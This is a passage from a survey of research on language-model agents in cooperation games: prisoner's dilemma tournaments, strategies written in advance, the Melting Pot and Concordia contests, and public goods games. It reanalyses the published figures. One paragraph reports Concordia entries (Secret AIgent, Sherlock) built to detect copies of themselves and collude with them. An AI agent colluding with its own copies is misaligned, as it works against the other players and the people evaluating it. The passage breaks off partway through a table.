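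Even GPT-4o mini's extinction is little evidence of how badly it scored. In the second phase, Gemini and suspicious tit-for-tat started with four copies each, and eight other strategies had two each. Gemini then rose to eight copies and suspicious tit-for-tat to seven. If the other eight had all kept two copies after rounding, the total would have been 31, seven too many. Step 4 would then have removed both copies of each of the three lowest scorers and one copy of the fourth-lowest. This matches the published table exactly: GPT-4o mini, tit-for-tat and generous tit-for-tat disappeared together, and win-stay lose-shift kept one copy. For this to happen, the eight strategies need only have scored, on average, 8 to 10% below the mean.

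Gradual already had no copies left after the first phase, while tit-for-tat still had both. The two strategies make the same first two moves, and only one match in 16 reaches a third round, so the difference in their survival was mostly luck.

GPT-4o mini's opening cooperation may not be typical of later models. In *CoopEval*, a benchmark presented at the ICML conference, recent models consistently defected in one-shot dilemmas, with or without extended reasoning. *why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns against being reassured by cooperation that results from strategic incompetence, because it may disappear as models improve. GPT-4o mini's cooperation in the 75% tournament is a plausible example, since it didn't help the model follow its instructions or survive.

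### How the models responded to the previous round

Payne and Alloui-Cros calculated how often each model cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They call the result a strategic fingerprint.

| Model and tournament | Both cooperated | Only the other defected | Only the model defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10% | 99.2% | 3.4% | 20.2% | 8.3% |
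| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 25% | 98.1% | 1.7% | 12.8% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini, 10% | 99.2% | 15.5% | 33.3% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o mini, 25% | 99.5% | 18.5% | 55.9% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Claude | 99.2% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, with Claude | 99.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98.7% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 39.7% |

In the third column, grim trigger would have 0% and tit-for-tat 100%. Gemini is close to grim trigger. Claude is closer to tit-for-tat in that column, and is more lenient than tit-for-tat after a betrayal. GPT-4o mini lies between the other two models.

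Gemini's low figure, like GPT-4's, could reflect exploitation as well as a grudge. Sorting the rounds by who defected first in each match would help distinguish them.

Forgiveness rates also depend on the opponents. GPT-4o mini forgave 15.5% of betrayals in the mixed tournament and 47.3% in the one with Claude, with the same prompt and the same chance of stopping. The mixed tournament included classic strategies that defected repeatedly whatever GPT-4o mini did, while the other language models mostly cooperated. Claude played only in the more cooperative tournament, so its 62.6% is comparable with GPT-4o mini's 47.3% and Gemini's 9.1%, but not with figures from other tournaments. When Payne and Alloui-Cros put a Random player back into the population each phase, GPT-4o mini forgave 23.4% of the time and Gemini 11.0%, both more often than in the ordinary 10% tournament.

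The paper reports that Claude outperformed GPT-4o mini by five copies to three in the tournament that included Claude. The reproduction rule probably exaggerates the difference. In phase three, Claude had four copies, Random had one, and GPT-4o mini, Gemini and Bayesian had five each. Suppose the four better strategies all scored about 10% above an average that Random pulled down. Claude's count then rounds to five and the others' to six, Random drops out, and the total is 23. Step 4 removes all three surplus copies from the lowest scorer of the four. If that was GPT-4o mini, even by a tiny margin, it fell from six to three, and every other count matches the published table.

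### Did the written reasons drive the choices?

Payne and Alloui-Cros took a random sample of about 3,200 of the written reasons, a tenth of the total. Two language models, a Gemini Flash model and Claude 3 Haiku (also one of the players), classified each reason by whether it referred to the length of the match explicitly, implicitly or not at all, and by whether it included a hypothesis about the opponent.

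The two coders, Gemini and Claude, agreed on 84.0% of the codes for match length and 86.6% of those for the opponent. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.75 for match length and 0.60 for the opponent. Most of the disagreement about opponents came from different definitions. Gemini counted only explicit labels, such as "a tit-for-tat player", while Claude counted any reason that depended on the opponent's moves. The analysis used the reasons on which both coders agreed.

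According to the main summary, Gemini mentioned the length of the match in about 95% of its reasons, and GPT-4o mini and its predecessor did so in 76%. The article's breakdown by tournament implies about 70% and 58%, so the exact rates are uncertain, but Gemini's is higher in both. In the 75% tournament, Gemini mentioned match length in 146 of 148 coded reasons and cooperated in one of them. OpenAI's models cooperated slightly more often when they mentioned match length (91.0%) than when they didn't (83.7%).

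Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that such patterns show the reasons are part of the decision. They also point out that a model writes its explanation before its move, so the move can depend on it. This order makes it possible, and even likely, that the explanation influences the move, but the correlations don't show that it does. The prompt and the record of play shape both the explanation and the move, so the two would be correlated even if the explanation had no effect.

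The models' mistakes are better evidence. In the 75% tournament, Gemini mentioned the horizon and still cooperated in only one coded case, where it had miscalculated the expected length as four rounds instead of 1.33. In another match, GPT-4o mini cooperated after writing that both players had always done so, although the opponent had just defected. Each move fits the mistaken text better than the facts. But a model already inclined to cooperate might write a sentence that suits cooperation, or a misreading of the record could produce both the false sentence and the move.

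Payne and Alloui-Cros did not run either of two experiments that could test whether Gemini's explanation affects its move. The first would change "four rounds" to "1.33 rounds" in the explanation, leave the rest alone and let the model continue to its move. The second would repeat a tournament with prompts that ask only for the letter.

They also argue that the models were reasoning instead of reciting what they had read about the game, because models with access to the same literature played differently. But training can also lead models to recite different parts of that literature. Gemini's miscalculated explanation recommends tit-for-tat by name as a strategy with a proven record, so it combines recall with calculation.

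### Strategies written before the match

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked models to describe a complete strategy in words instead of choosing one move at a time. GPT-4o then turned each strategy into a computer program. This avoids a known weakness of language models, which can miss simple patterns in a list of moves, and lets people inspect a strategy before anyone uses it.

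GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompts: plain, disguised and self-critical. Zúñiga Bolívar later reused these prompts. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a story about academics hiding findings from a colleague, so the researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering.

Matches lasted 1,000 rounds. Selection followed a Moran process, a standard model of evolution in small populations. Each of twelve players had one of the three attitudes and drew a random strategy of that attitude for every match. After all the players had met, a copy of one player, chosen with probability proportional to total payoff, replaced a random player. This was repeated until only one attitude remained. If payoffs made no difference, an attitude's chance of winning would equal its starting share of the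 population.

The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over in 100 runs. In the last two columns, eight of the twelve players started with that attitude. "Errors" means each move had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite.

| Model and prompt | Equal start | Equal start, errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
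| GPT-4o, self-criticism | 19% | 28% | 49% | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plain | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-criticism | 16% | 37% | 50% | 60% |
| Expected if payoffs made no difference | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Without errors, aggressive strategies were usually at a disadvantage. Most cooperative and neutral strategies opened with cooperation and then played roughly like tit-for-tat, so they soon retaliated against aggressive players. Self-criticism made aggressive strategies more successful, mainly by making them cooperate more. Willis and colleagues consider this dangerous because it narrows the gap between aggressive and cooperative strategies, though aggressive strategies that cooperate more also do less harm to their partners.

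Errors helped the aggressive attitude from an equal start in all four rows. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors disguise aggression, since a defection might be an accident. Their payoff tables point to a simpler cause, at least for Claude: the cooperators lost points by punishing each other's accidents. With the plain prompt, Claude's cooperative strategies earned 2.99 points a round from one another without errors and 2.07 with them. Its aggressive strategies earned about the same from cooperators either way, 1.42 without errors and 1.45 with them.

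Two tit-for-tat players with the same error rate would average 2.25, because over a long match all four outcomes become equally common. Claude's cooperative strategies therefore recovered from mistakes less well than tit-for-tat does, while GPT-4o's recovered better, earning 2.62. When the prompt disguised the game as a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation, Claude's cooperative strategies were more forgiving and earned 2.51.

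Zúñiga Bolívar found the same effect of errors in the four newer models. From an equal start, errors made aggressive takeovers more common with every model and every prompt. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the plain prompt, aggressive takeovers rose from 2% to 24%.

Two other experiments changed which agents interacted. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents were arranged in a network, and their written strategies spread and mutated over 100 generations. Cooperation persisted in English, French and Hindi, but its stability depended heavily on the shape of the network. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, the larger groups ended up with mostly selfish strategies and low payoffs. Players saw only how many others had cooperated, so they couldn't retaliate against individual defectors.

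### Against 240 classic strategies

Singh and colleagues entered language models in a tournament with 240 classic strategies and no selection. Games either lasted 50 rounds, which the players knew, or were open-ended. Every pairing played 20 times. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models did at least as well as the best classic strategies, and that they were nice (not the first to defect), provocable (quick to retaliate) and generous.

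The paper never names the models, so nobody can check the result or tell which models it applies to. An appendix lists forgiveness and retaliation rates for 13 classic strategies but none for the language models. Some of the listed values contradict the strategies' definitions. For example, suspicious tit-for-tat copies its opponent's last move, but the appendix gives it a forgiveness rate of 100% and a retaliation rate of 0%.

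The results on betrayal are also reported inconsistently. Opponents switched strategy mid-game, and the researchers compared how the models and ten people adjusted. In the results table, the models took 3.7 rounds to recover and the people took 5.4. The introduction states that the models adapted more slowly than people, while the abstract states that they rivaled or surpassed people. According to the text, people cooperated more than the models after the switch, but the table lists cooperation rates of 62.3% for people and 66.8% for the models.

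The payoffs in that table can't be points per round either. The table lists a payoff of 4.25 for models that faced a fixed opponent and cooperated 81.4% of the time. A player earns at most 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so at that rate the average could be no more than 3.37 points per round.

### Retaliation and forgiveness in the three tournaments

All three groups describe players that usually cooperate first, keep cooperating while the other side does, and retaliate when it defects. The clear exceptions are Gemini in the tournament with a 75% stopping probability and the aggressive strategies that Willis and colleagues requested. Payne and Alloui-Cros give the firmest numbers on retaliation by unscripted models. In their tournaments among the classic strategies with stopping probabilities of 10% and 25%, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered at least 96% of betrayals with a defection,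 and GPT-4o mini answered more than 80%.

The studies' findings on forgiveness are much less consistent. Singh and colleagues call their models generous but don't give a rate. Claude was the most forgiving model in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament, yet the strategies it wrote for Willis and colleagues were the worst at recovering from accidents. In the tournament, Claude 3 Haiku chose each move after seeing what had happened, mostly among cooperative partners, while Willis and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet set its rules in advance.

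Attributing a fixed style to a developer is risky. Zúñiga Bolívar considers Payne and Alloui-Cros's results independent support for a pattern in which Gemini models are aggressive and OpenAI models cooperative. With his plain prompt and an equal start, however, aggressive strategies took over in 2% of runs for each of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini. Gemini's higher rates appeared when he disguised the game or asked for self-criticism. His results also differ considerably between the two Gemini models.

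## The Melting Pot and Concordia contests and their 2025 analyses

Every match in the previous section's tournaments was the same two-move game, with its rules stated in the prompt. Two contests at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, tested whether agents could cooperate with strangers in less familiar situations. The 2023 contest used Melting Pot, a collection of small video-game worlds, and was aimed at agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward). The 2024 contest used Concordia, where language-model agents talk and act in a story. Analyses from 2025 found that high scores in the Melting Pot contest did not reliably indicate cooperative ability, and that most Concordia entries did no better than a simple baseline.

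### Substrates, background populations and modes

Agents that train together can adapt so closely to one another that they fail with other partners, which *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) describes as overfitting. To address this, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced tests that place agents in a familiar environment with partners they have not met.

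In Melting Pot, a substrate is the world, made up of the map, the objects and the rules of movement and reward. The background population is a fixed set of other players, which the organizers train in advance and keep hidden. A substrate and a background population together make a scenario. The players under test are the focal players. Developers may train them in the substrate for as long as they like, but never against the background population.

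In Commons Harvest, for example, players pick apples from several patches, and a patch that loses its last apple never regrows. In resident mode, focal players are the majority. In an eight-player game, six of them might share the map with two greedy background players who strip every patch. The focal players' score depends on keeping the harvest going despite this minority. In visitor mode, focal players are the minority. One of them might join seven background players who always leave the last apple and temporarily knock out anyone who takes it. The newcomer's score depends on noticing and following this custom.

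Another mode, universalization, makes every player a copy of the same agent, which exposes agents that depend on others to do the work. In the Clean Up substrate, for instance, berries stop growing if nobody cleans the river. An agent that only picks berries can do well if other players clean, but it will run out of berries if every player is a copy of it.

The main score is the average reward of the focal players. It leaves out the background players' rewards, so a focal player can score highly by exploiting generous background players. Leibo and colleagues suggest also measuring the background players' rewards, as a secondary measure, to find out whether the focal players harm them.

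### The last apple in Commons Harvest

Apples in Commons Harvest regrow at random, and the chance is higher when more apples remain nearby. In an example with simplified numbers, five players share a patch with one apple left. If they all leave it alone, the patch recovers and yields 20 more apples before the game ends, or four for each player. If anyone picks it, that player gets one apple and no more apples grow there.

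A player should hold back if they expect the others to do the same, because four apples are better than one, but should pick the apple first if they expect somebody else to pick it. Both outcomes are stable, so the group's success depends on whether the players trust one another.

Near the end of the game, the incentives become those of a prisoner's dilemma. If the patch would yield only four more apples, each player's share is 0.8, so a player earns more by picking the last apple, whatever the others do, although this leaves the group with one apple instead of four. A group that has shared a patch peacefully for most of the game may therefore destroy it in the last few moments.

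This game has no explicit "defect" action. Players have to infer from another player's movements whether that player is greedy or just hungry, because Melting Pot doesn't let them talk to each other. To measure a forgiveness rate, a researcher would first have to decide which movements count as a betrayal and which as a return to cooperation.

In two variants of the game, the apples grow in rooms. One player can defend a room in the first variant, but it takes two players in the second. Leibo and colleagues also built an eight-player version of the prisoner's dilemma in which players walk around collecting "cooperate" and "defect" items. When two players meet, the items they carry determine their payoffs.

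Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximize the whole group's reward often coped worse with strangers than agents trained to maximize their own. A plausible explanation is that a group trained for its collective reward rarely meets anyone who exploits it, so its members don't learn to defend themselves and, like agents that always cooperate, are easy to exploit.

### The 2023 contest

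Twenty-three teams took part in the Melting Pot contest. The organizers said in their announcement, NeurIPS's *Melting Pot Contest*, that the score would represent cooperative intelligence. Each team could submit up to three entries to the final phase, which tested them on 51 scenarios the teams had not seen.

The organizers rescaled the scores so that 0 matched the worst of several baseline agents and 1 matched the best. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, estimate an average of about 1.2 across the 26 entries they analysed, so the typical entry beat the best baseline. However, in an average over 51 scenarios, a few very high scores could make up for many below 1.

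Tešić and colleagues also cite the finding in *Melting Pot Contest*, by Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, that the winner used a policy written by hand for particular substrates. This was a good way to win, since the substrates were public and only the background populations were hidden. But it shows that an entrant can score well on a test of cooperative intelligence without building an agent that learns to cooperate.

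### How Tešić and colleagues inferred ability profiles

Tešić and colleagues used a statistical method called Measurement Layouts to estimate a profile of abilities for each entry, because an average score doesn't show why an entry did well. The method compares an entry's scores in scenarios that require an ability with its scores in scenarios that don't.

The contest organizers had labelled each scenario with the demands it made on a player, choosing from a list of 16 that included reciprocity, forgiveness, sanctioning and following conventions. The labels for teaching and sanctioning always appeared together, and so did those for time pressure, partner choice and ostracism. Tešić and colleagues kept one label from each of these two groups, then dropped every label that was not associated with lower scores. Seven remained: reciprocity, forgiveness, teaching, time pressure, following conventions,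 dealing with prosocial newcomers, and being a visitor.

For each entry, the model has an ability θ for each of the seven demands and a single base chance ρ, all between 0 and 1. The expected score in a scenario is the product of seven factors, one for each demand. The factor is that demand's θ if the scenario makes the demand, and ρ if it doesn't. A computer then searches for the values that best fit the entry's scores.

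Tešić and colleagues describe ρ as the chance of success when a scenario makes no demands, but their formula gives an expected score of ρ⁷ in that case, so an entry with a ρ of 0.84 would score about 0.29. An ability, θ, is meaningful only relative to ρ. If an entry's θ for reciprocity is half its ρ, its expected score halves in scenarios that require reciprocity. The same requirement raises the score when θ is larger than ρ, even though it is supposed to make the scenario harder.

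The next table applies the formula to two entries from the full list of estimates. One comes from Team 1, all of whose entries were among the higher scorers, and the other from Team 4. (Tešić and colleagues discuss only entries whose scores the model predicted reasonably well, and not every entry on the list met that standard.)

| | Team 1, entry 3 | Team 4, entry 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Base chance ρ | 0.84 | 0.81 |
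| Ability as a visitor | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| Reciprocity | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Forgiveness | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Expected score, no demands | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Expected score, reciprocity only | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Expected score, visitor only | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Expected score, visitor and reciprocity | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Team 1's entry loses half its score when a scenario requires reciprocity, while Team 4's loses nothing. Team 1's entry does best as a visitor, so a contest with many visitor scenarios would favour it. The score doesn't include the hosts' rewards, so the entry may have done well either by fitting in or by taking advantage of its hosts.

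### Were the high scorers more prosocial?

According to Tešić and colleagues, the higher-scoring entries had larger estimates for some abilities, but several lower-scoring entries did better on reciprocity, following conventions and dealing with prosocial newcomers. Estimates of forgiveness did not distinguish the entries. In the table, the 94% intervals for forgiveness overlap for Team 1's entry (0.65 to 0.97) and Team 4's (0.55 to 0.83).

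The clearest difference was that the top entries had a higher base chance. Tešić and colleagues suspect that these entries specialized in scenarios where cooperation brought no advantage, and so exploited a weakness in the contest. The winner's hand-written policy makes this plausible. The base chance alone is weaker evidence, because an agent that finds apples faster would also have a high base chance. Tešić and colleagues also mention general competence as a possible reason.

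One weakness of the profiles is that they measure scores rather than behavior. An entry that never forgives anybody can still get a high estimate for forgiveness if it earns a lot in scenarios that the organizers labelled with forgiveness. This estimate therefore can't be compared with the forgiveness rates from the prisoner's dilemma.

The labels also overlap. An entry labelled good at "teaching" could equally be good at sanctioning, since no scenario required one without the other.

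The check on the model's predictions was easier than it sounds. Each scenario supplied 16 averages of five games, for a total of 816 data points per entry. Tešić and colleagues used 653 of them to fit the model and the rest to test it. Since 653 is not a multiple of 16, at least one scenario must have had data in both sets. The model was mostly predicting new games in scenarios it had been fitted to, whereas the contest was about unfamiliar ones. The intervals are also probably too narrow, because the 16 averages from one scenario are not independent tests of an ability.

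### Language models among the apples

In *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024) put language models into Commons Harvest. GPT-4 chose the actions, and GPT-3.5 handled most other tasks, such as planning and reflecting on past events. The models had trouble reading a map made of symbols, so the researchers described the surroundings in sentences with coordinates. The researchers also told the models how apples regrow, which agents trained by reinforcement learning have to discover for themselves.

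On each turn, an agent could go somewhere, explore, stay put or attack another player. A successful attack removed the victim for five steps. Three agents usually played for up to 100 rounds, and the researchers ran each version ten times. In some versions, they told the agents to be cooperative or selfish, sometimes defining what that meant in the game.

Agents without any such instruction earned the most, followed by the selfish agents and then the cooperative ones. Mosquera and colleagues attribute this mainly to the cooperative agents' reluctance to attack. The models seemed to treat cooperation as never harming anyone, even though an attack was the only way to stop a player who was stripping a tree. The cooperative agents were more peaceful but not noticeably more careful with the trees, since the instructions made little difference to how often agents approached the last apple on a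 tree.

The result resembles the problem of the generous donor who rewards free riders, but the attacks may not have worked as punishment. Removing a player for five steps also reduces picking and gives the tree more time to recover, which would raise the harvest even if the victim learned nothing. To separate the two effects, the researchers could have removed players at random, as often as the agents attacked one another, and compared the harvests.

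In another version, the researchers told all three agents that one of them, Pedro, was entirely selfish and a danger to the trees, and told Pedro to play that way. The other two aimed 86% of their attacks exclusively at him, compared with about half if they had chosen randomly between their two possible targets. So the models acted on a bad reputation they were given, but they did not have to form that judgement themselves. A run with a false warning about a harmless Pedro would have shown whether they checked the warning against his behaviour.

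Only one version used part of Melting Pot's background population. In it, two language-model agents played against two reinforcement-learning bots that picked every apple they could. The bots earned more on average, although at least one agent beat a bot in half the runs. The bots attacked almost five times as often, but the agents' attacks were more than twice as likely to hit. The article is inconsistent about which side destroyed more trees. It was the agents according to the main text, but the bots according to the caption of the relevant chart.

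With only one tree on the map, cooperative agents kept it alive slightly longer than the others but earned no more. Mosquera and colleagues conclude that the agents were willing to cooperate but did not understand how. That fairly describes GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this set-up, where the agents also could not talk to one another.

### Concordia and its contest

Agents in Concordia act mainly by talking. Each agent reads a description of its situation and writes its intended action in ordinary language. A language model called the Game Master then determines what happens, much as the leader of a tabletop role-playing game would. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues published the results of the NeurIPS 2024 contest in December 2025, in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. The contest attracted 197 participants, who made 878 submission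 attempts, and 25 teams entered a final agent.

The rules required every agent to run on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, and limited how often an agent could call the model at each step. These restrictions kept richer teams from buying an advantage. Each team submitted only the surrounding program, which decides what the agent remembers, which questions it asks the model and how it combines the answers.

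From September to November 2024, teams could test an agent once a day on public scenarios and see its score. The final evaluation used 14 unseen scenarios in the same five substrates, but with different times, places, numbers of players and background populations. Each agent also received a character with its own life story, which the team could not know in advance.

The background players followed simple patterns of human behaviour, such as naive altruism, stubbornness or cooperating only if others do. Resident and visitor modes worked as in Melting Pot. In resident mode, an agent was mostly surrounded by copies of itself, and some teams tried to take advantage of this. Secret AIgent tried to detect its clones and cooperate with them, while Sherlock looked for potential colluders and changed its strategy if it found any. The two agents finished 20th and 23rd out of 26 (the 25 entries and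 a baseline), so recognizing copies either was difficult for Gemma or brought little benefit.

### Reality Show and Labor Collective Action

Two of the five substrates resemble the repeated dilemmas in the rest of this literature. In Reality Show, contestants play a series of small games. They discuss their plans before each one and then commit to a choice. The games include the prisoner's dilemma and two others:

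- In Chicken, the worst outcome for both players is that both defect. A player who expects the other to defect does better by giving way.
- In Stag Hunt, both players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does worst.

An agent that responds to defection the same way in every game will do badly in at least one of these games. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a constant defector protects the player. In Chicken, the same retaliation gives both sides their worst result, so grim trigger hurts the player who uses it. In Stag Hunt, a player who never forgives a defection prevents both sides from returning to the outcome they both prefer.

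Labor Collective Action is a group dilemma in which workers decide each day whether to strike or go to work. If enough of them strike, the boss raises everyone's wages, including those of workers who didn't strike. Another character, a labour organizer, encourages the strike.

To see the incentives, suppose there are five workers, a day's work pays 2, and a strike by at least four of them brings each worker a raise worth 3. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

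| Other workers on strike | Payoff for striking | Payoff for working |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 |

A worker does better by striking only if their participation decides the outcome. If all five strike, each earns 3, but any one of them could have earned 5 by working while the other four won the raise.

Tit-for-tat works poorly here because a striker who retaliates against yesterday's strikebreaker by going to work today may make the strike fail, which hurts the other strikers as much as the offender. The workers need a way to pressure one person, such as persuasion, criticism or the threat of a bad reputation, and the game allows all of these because the players can talk.

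The other three substrates are less like a repeated dilemma. In Pub Coordination, friends who prefer different pubs try to meet in the same one, and some pubs close unexpectedly. In Haggling, merchants bargain over the price of fruit. In State Formation, the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders while trying to keep the support of influential villagers.

Smith and colleagues report scores for whole scenarios, not what an agent did after another betrayed it, so the contest provides no forgiveness rate, even for the prisoner's dilemma in Reality Show.

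### Scores and rankings

Smith and colleagues rescaled each scenario so that 0 was the lowest possible score and 1 the highest. The average agent scored 0.426, with a standard error of 0.005. Results varied widely between scenarios, with an average close to 0.9 in one of them. Some of the gap between 0.426 and 1 may depend on background players whom nobody could have persuaded, so the score does not mean that agents cooperated 42.6% of the time.

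The comparison with the baseline is easier to interpret. The organizers' baseline, called the rational agent, ran on the same model in the same scenarios as the entries. The 25 teams had worked for months, but only five of their entries did significantly better than the baseline, and the rest were about as good or significantly worse. If no entry were really better, we would expect fewer than one to pass this test by chance, so the five results are unlikely to be a statistical accident.

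Smith and colleagues also ranked the agents with Elo ratings, which chess players use to estimate who would win a match. The best five and the rational agent then played a final round.

| Agent | Main idea | Elo in the evaluation | Elo in the final |
|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | Picks a personality to counter the current opponents | 1588 | 1433 |
| Fluffyagent | Builds a model of the situation, then asks for a trusted adviser's opinion | 1577 | 1538 |
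| Super agent | Considers each player's state of mind and avoids risk | 1566 | 1476 |
| Cgcal | Looks for common ground without forgetting its own expected profit | 1564 | 1561 |
| Loss aversion agent | Rates each action for possible loss and picks the lowest | 1562 | 1533 |
| Rational agent | Baseline | 1477 | 1459 |

MegaMind led the rational agent by 111 points in the evaluation, which on the usual Elo scale means it would come out ahead in about 65% of comparisons. In the final, it fell below the rational agent. Three other ranking methods place MegaMind fourth and the rational agent last, so their order depends on the method. All four methods produce the same top three, with Cgcal first.

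MegaMind's fall shows why the background population matters so much in these contests. MegaMind was built to counter its opponents, and it did best against the organizers' players, most of which seemed scripted, and worst against other teams' agents, at least by Elo. Cgcal had been only fourth in the evaluation, but its mixture of common ground and self-interest suited the tougher opponents in the final. Ratings from one final can't show that this mixture is generally better, because the two agents also differ in many other ways.

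### Which abilities the agents lacked

Before the contest, the organizers tagged each substrate with the abilities they thought it would require. Smith and colleagues then estimated how much each tag lowered an agent's score. The tags for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the average agent's score by between 10 and 20 percentage points, a large drop given that the average score was 42.6%.

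Tagging the substrates in advance was a good precaution because it prevented anyone from adjusting the tags to fit the results. The effects of individual tags are hard to separate, though, because most substrates have several tags.

| Tag | Reality Show | Pub Coordination | Haggling | Labor Collective Action | State Formation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Yes | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
| Negotiation | | | Yes | | Yes |
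| Discouraging antisocial behaviour | Yes | | | Yes | |
| Calculation | Yes | | Yes | Yes | |
| Following conventions | Yes | | | | |
| Coordination | | Yes | | | |
| Hidden information | | Yes | | | |
| Social networks | | Yes | | | |

Reality Show and Labor Collective Action have the same tags except for following conventions. If every scenario had exactly the tags of its substrate, the estimated negative effect of following conventions would come from the difference in performance between these two substrates, whatever caused it. For example, agents might have done worse in Reality Show because Gemma confused Chicken with the prisoner's dilemma. The effects of coordination, hidden information and social networks would also be impossible to separate, because all three tags occur only in Pub Coordination. Individual scenarios may have had more varied tags, but 14 would still be very few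 for separating eight effects.

Smith and colleagues also inferred ability profiles with the method that Tešić and colleagues had used for Melting Pot. They added the substrate and the mode to the demands, and showed profiles only for agents whose scores the model predicted with an R² of at least 0.35 on held-out test data. In these profiles, persuasion was the main ability that set the best agents apart from the rational agent. The lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

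The second result is the contest's most direct evidence on how agents respond to defectors. It suggests that the weakest agents tolerated too much from others or objected without effect. But that tag occurs only in Reality Show and Labor Collective Action, so the same agents may instead have been bad at the payoff calculations that both substrates also require.

Smith and colleagues take the negative effects as a sign that the contest tests what it was meant to. For the profiles, this reasoning is partly circular, because Smith and colleagues kept only tags that were associated with lower scores. Any feature that makes a scenario harder will lower scores, including a confusing description or a long list of characters.

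### What a 9-billion-parameter model can and cannot tell

The contest tested 25 programs on one model, Gemma, so a poor result could be due to either the program or the model. Gemma sometimes produced meaningless output, and participants often found that an agent promised one thing in conversation and then did another. A broken promise looks like a betrayal in the prisoner's dilemma, but a small model in a long story may only have lost track of its plan. Far more capable models have appeared since 2024, and they may not share this problem.

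A survey of 20 teams adds to the suspicion that the ranking partly measured engineering skill. Teams that rated themselves highly at programming tended to finish higher (a correlation of −0.81 with final rank, where 1 is best). Knowledge of game theory correlated weakly with a worse rank (0.20).

Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones. Smith and colleagues think the teams may have overfitted their agents to the public scenarios, which the daily feedback made easy. The hidden scenarios also included some background players who were not inclined to cooperate, whereas all those used during development were. An agent that had learned to trust everybody would lose points against the uncooperative players even if its team had never tuned it to a particular scenario. Scoring the hidden scenarios with cooperative players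 separately from those with uncooperative players would help decide between the two explanations.

The score is based on the assumption that cooperation is success. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024* (2024) defines cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare. The organizers chose scenarios where an agent could do well only by finding gains for both sides. Smith and colleagues describe the score both as the share of players who cooperate and as the agent's own return, which are supposed to rise together in these scenarios.

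This is reasonable for a contest meant to encourage cooperation, but it makes the results hard to compare with those of the repeated games. GPT-4's permanent defection in 2023, for example, was successful judged by its own points, but not by the share of players who cooperated. A low score in Concordia can therefore mean that an agent was incompetent or that it competently pursued a different goal.

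Smith and colleagues have released the scenarios and the submitted agents, so other researchers can repeat the evaluation. The most useful rerun would keep the 25 programs and the Game Master unchanged and give only the agents a stronger model. If scores rose in every scenario, Gemma would have been the main obstacle. If they rose mostly in Haggling and stayed low in Reality Show and Labor Collective Action, the difficulty would be dealing with people who defect.

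## Reasoning models, sanctions and gossip, 2025 to 2026

The Concordia contest kept the model the same and varied the program around it. Two research groups have since compared different models in the same game, and they disagree about whether stronger reasoning makes agents less cooperative. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models contributed less to a shared project than conventional models did. Zhu, Lin and colleagues replied in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) that reasoning models follow incentives, while conventional chat models often cooperate even when the incentives don't favor it. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the incentives and instructions that the groups gave their agents. Newer releases have since replaced most of the models they tested.

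### Seven agents and a shared project

In the experiment by Piedrahita and colleagues, seven copies of one model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each agent gets 20 tokens a round and decides how many to contribute to a project. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and divides the result equally among the group, regardless of who contributed. If all seven contribute everything, each has 32 tokens instead of 20. But each contributed token returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the agent that gave it, so an agent that considers only the current round keeps everything.

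Before contributing, each agent chooses one of two groups, as people did in an experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006). Members of the sanctioning group see one another's contributions and can then spend up to 20 further tokens on rewards and punishments. A reward token costs the giver 1 and adds 1 to the recipient's payoff. A punishment token costs 1 and removes 3. Members of the other group can't do either. (The reported payoffs imply that they get the further 20 tokens too, and keep them.)

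The game tests whether agents enforce a norm, but it is a weak test of forgiveness. Agents can't talk, and their identifying numbers change at random every round, so they can't return a favour to a particular agent or hold a grudge against one. The prompts printed in the paper include no goal or information about when the game ends.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Contributed 5 or less | Payoff per round |
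|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 48.1 |
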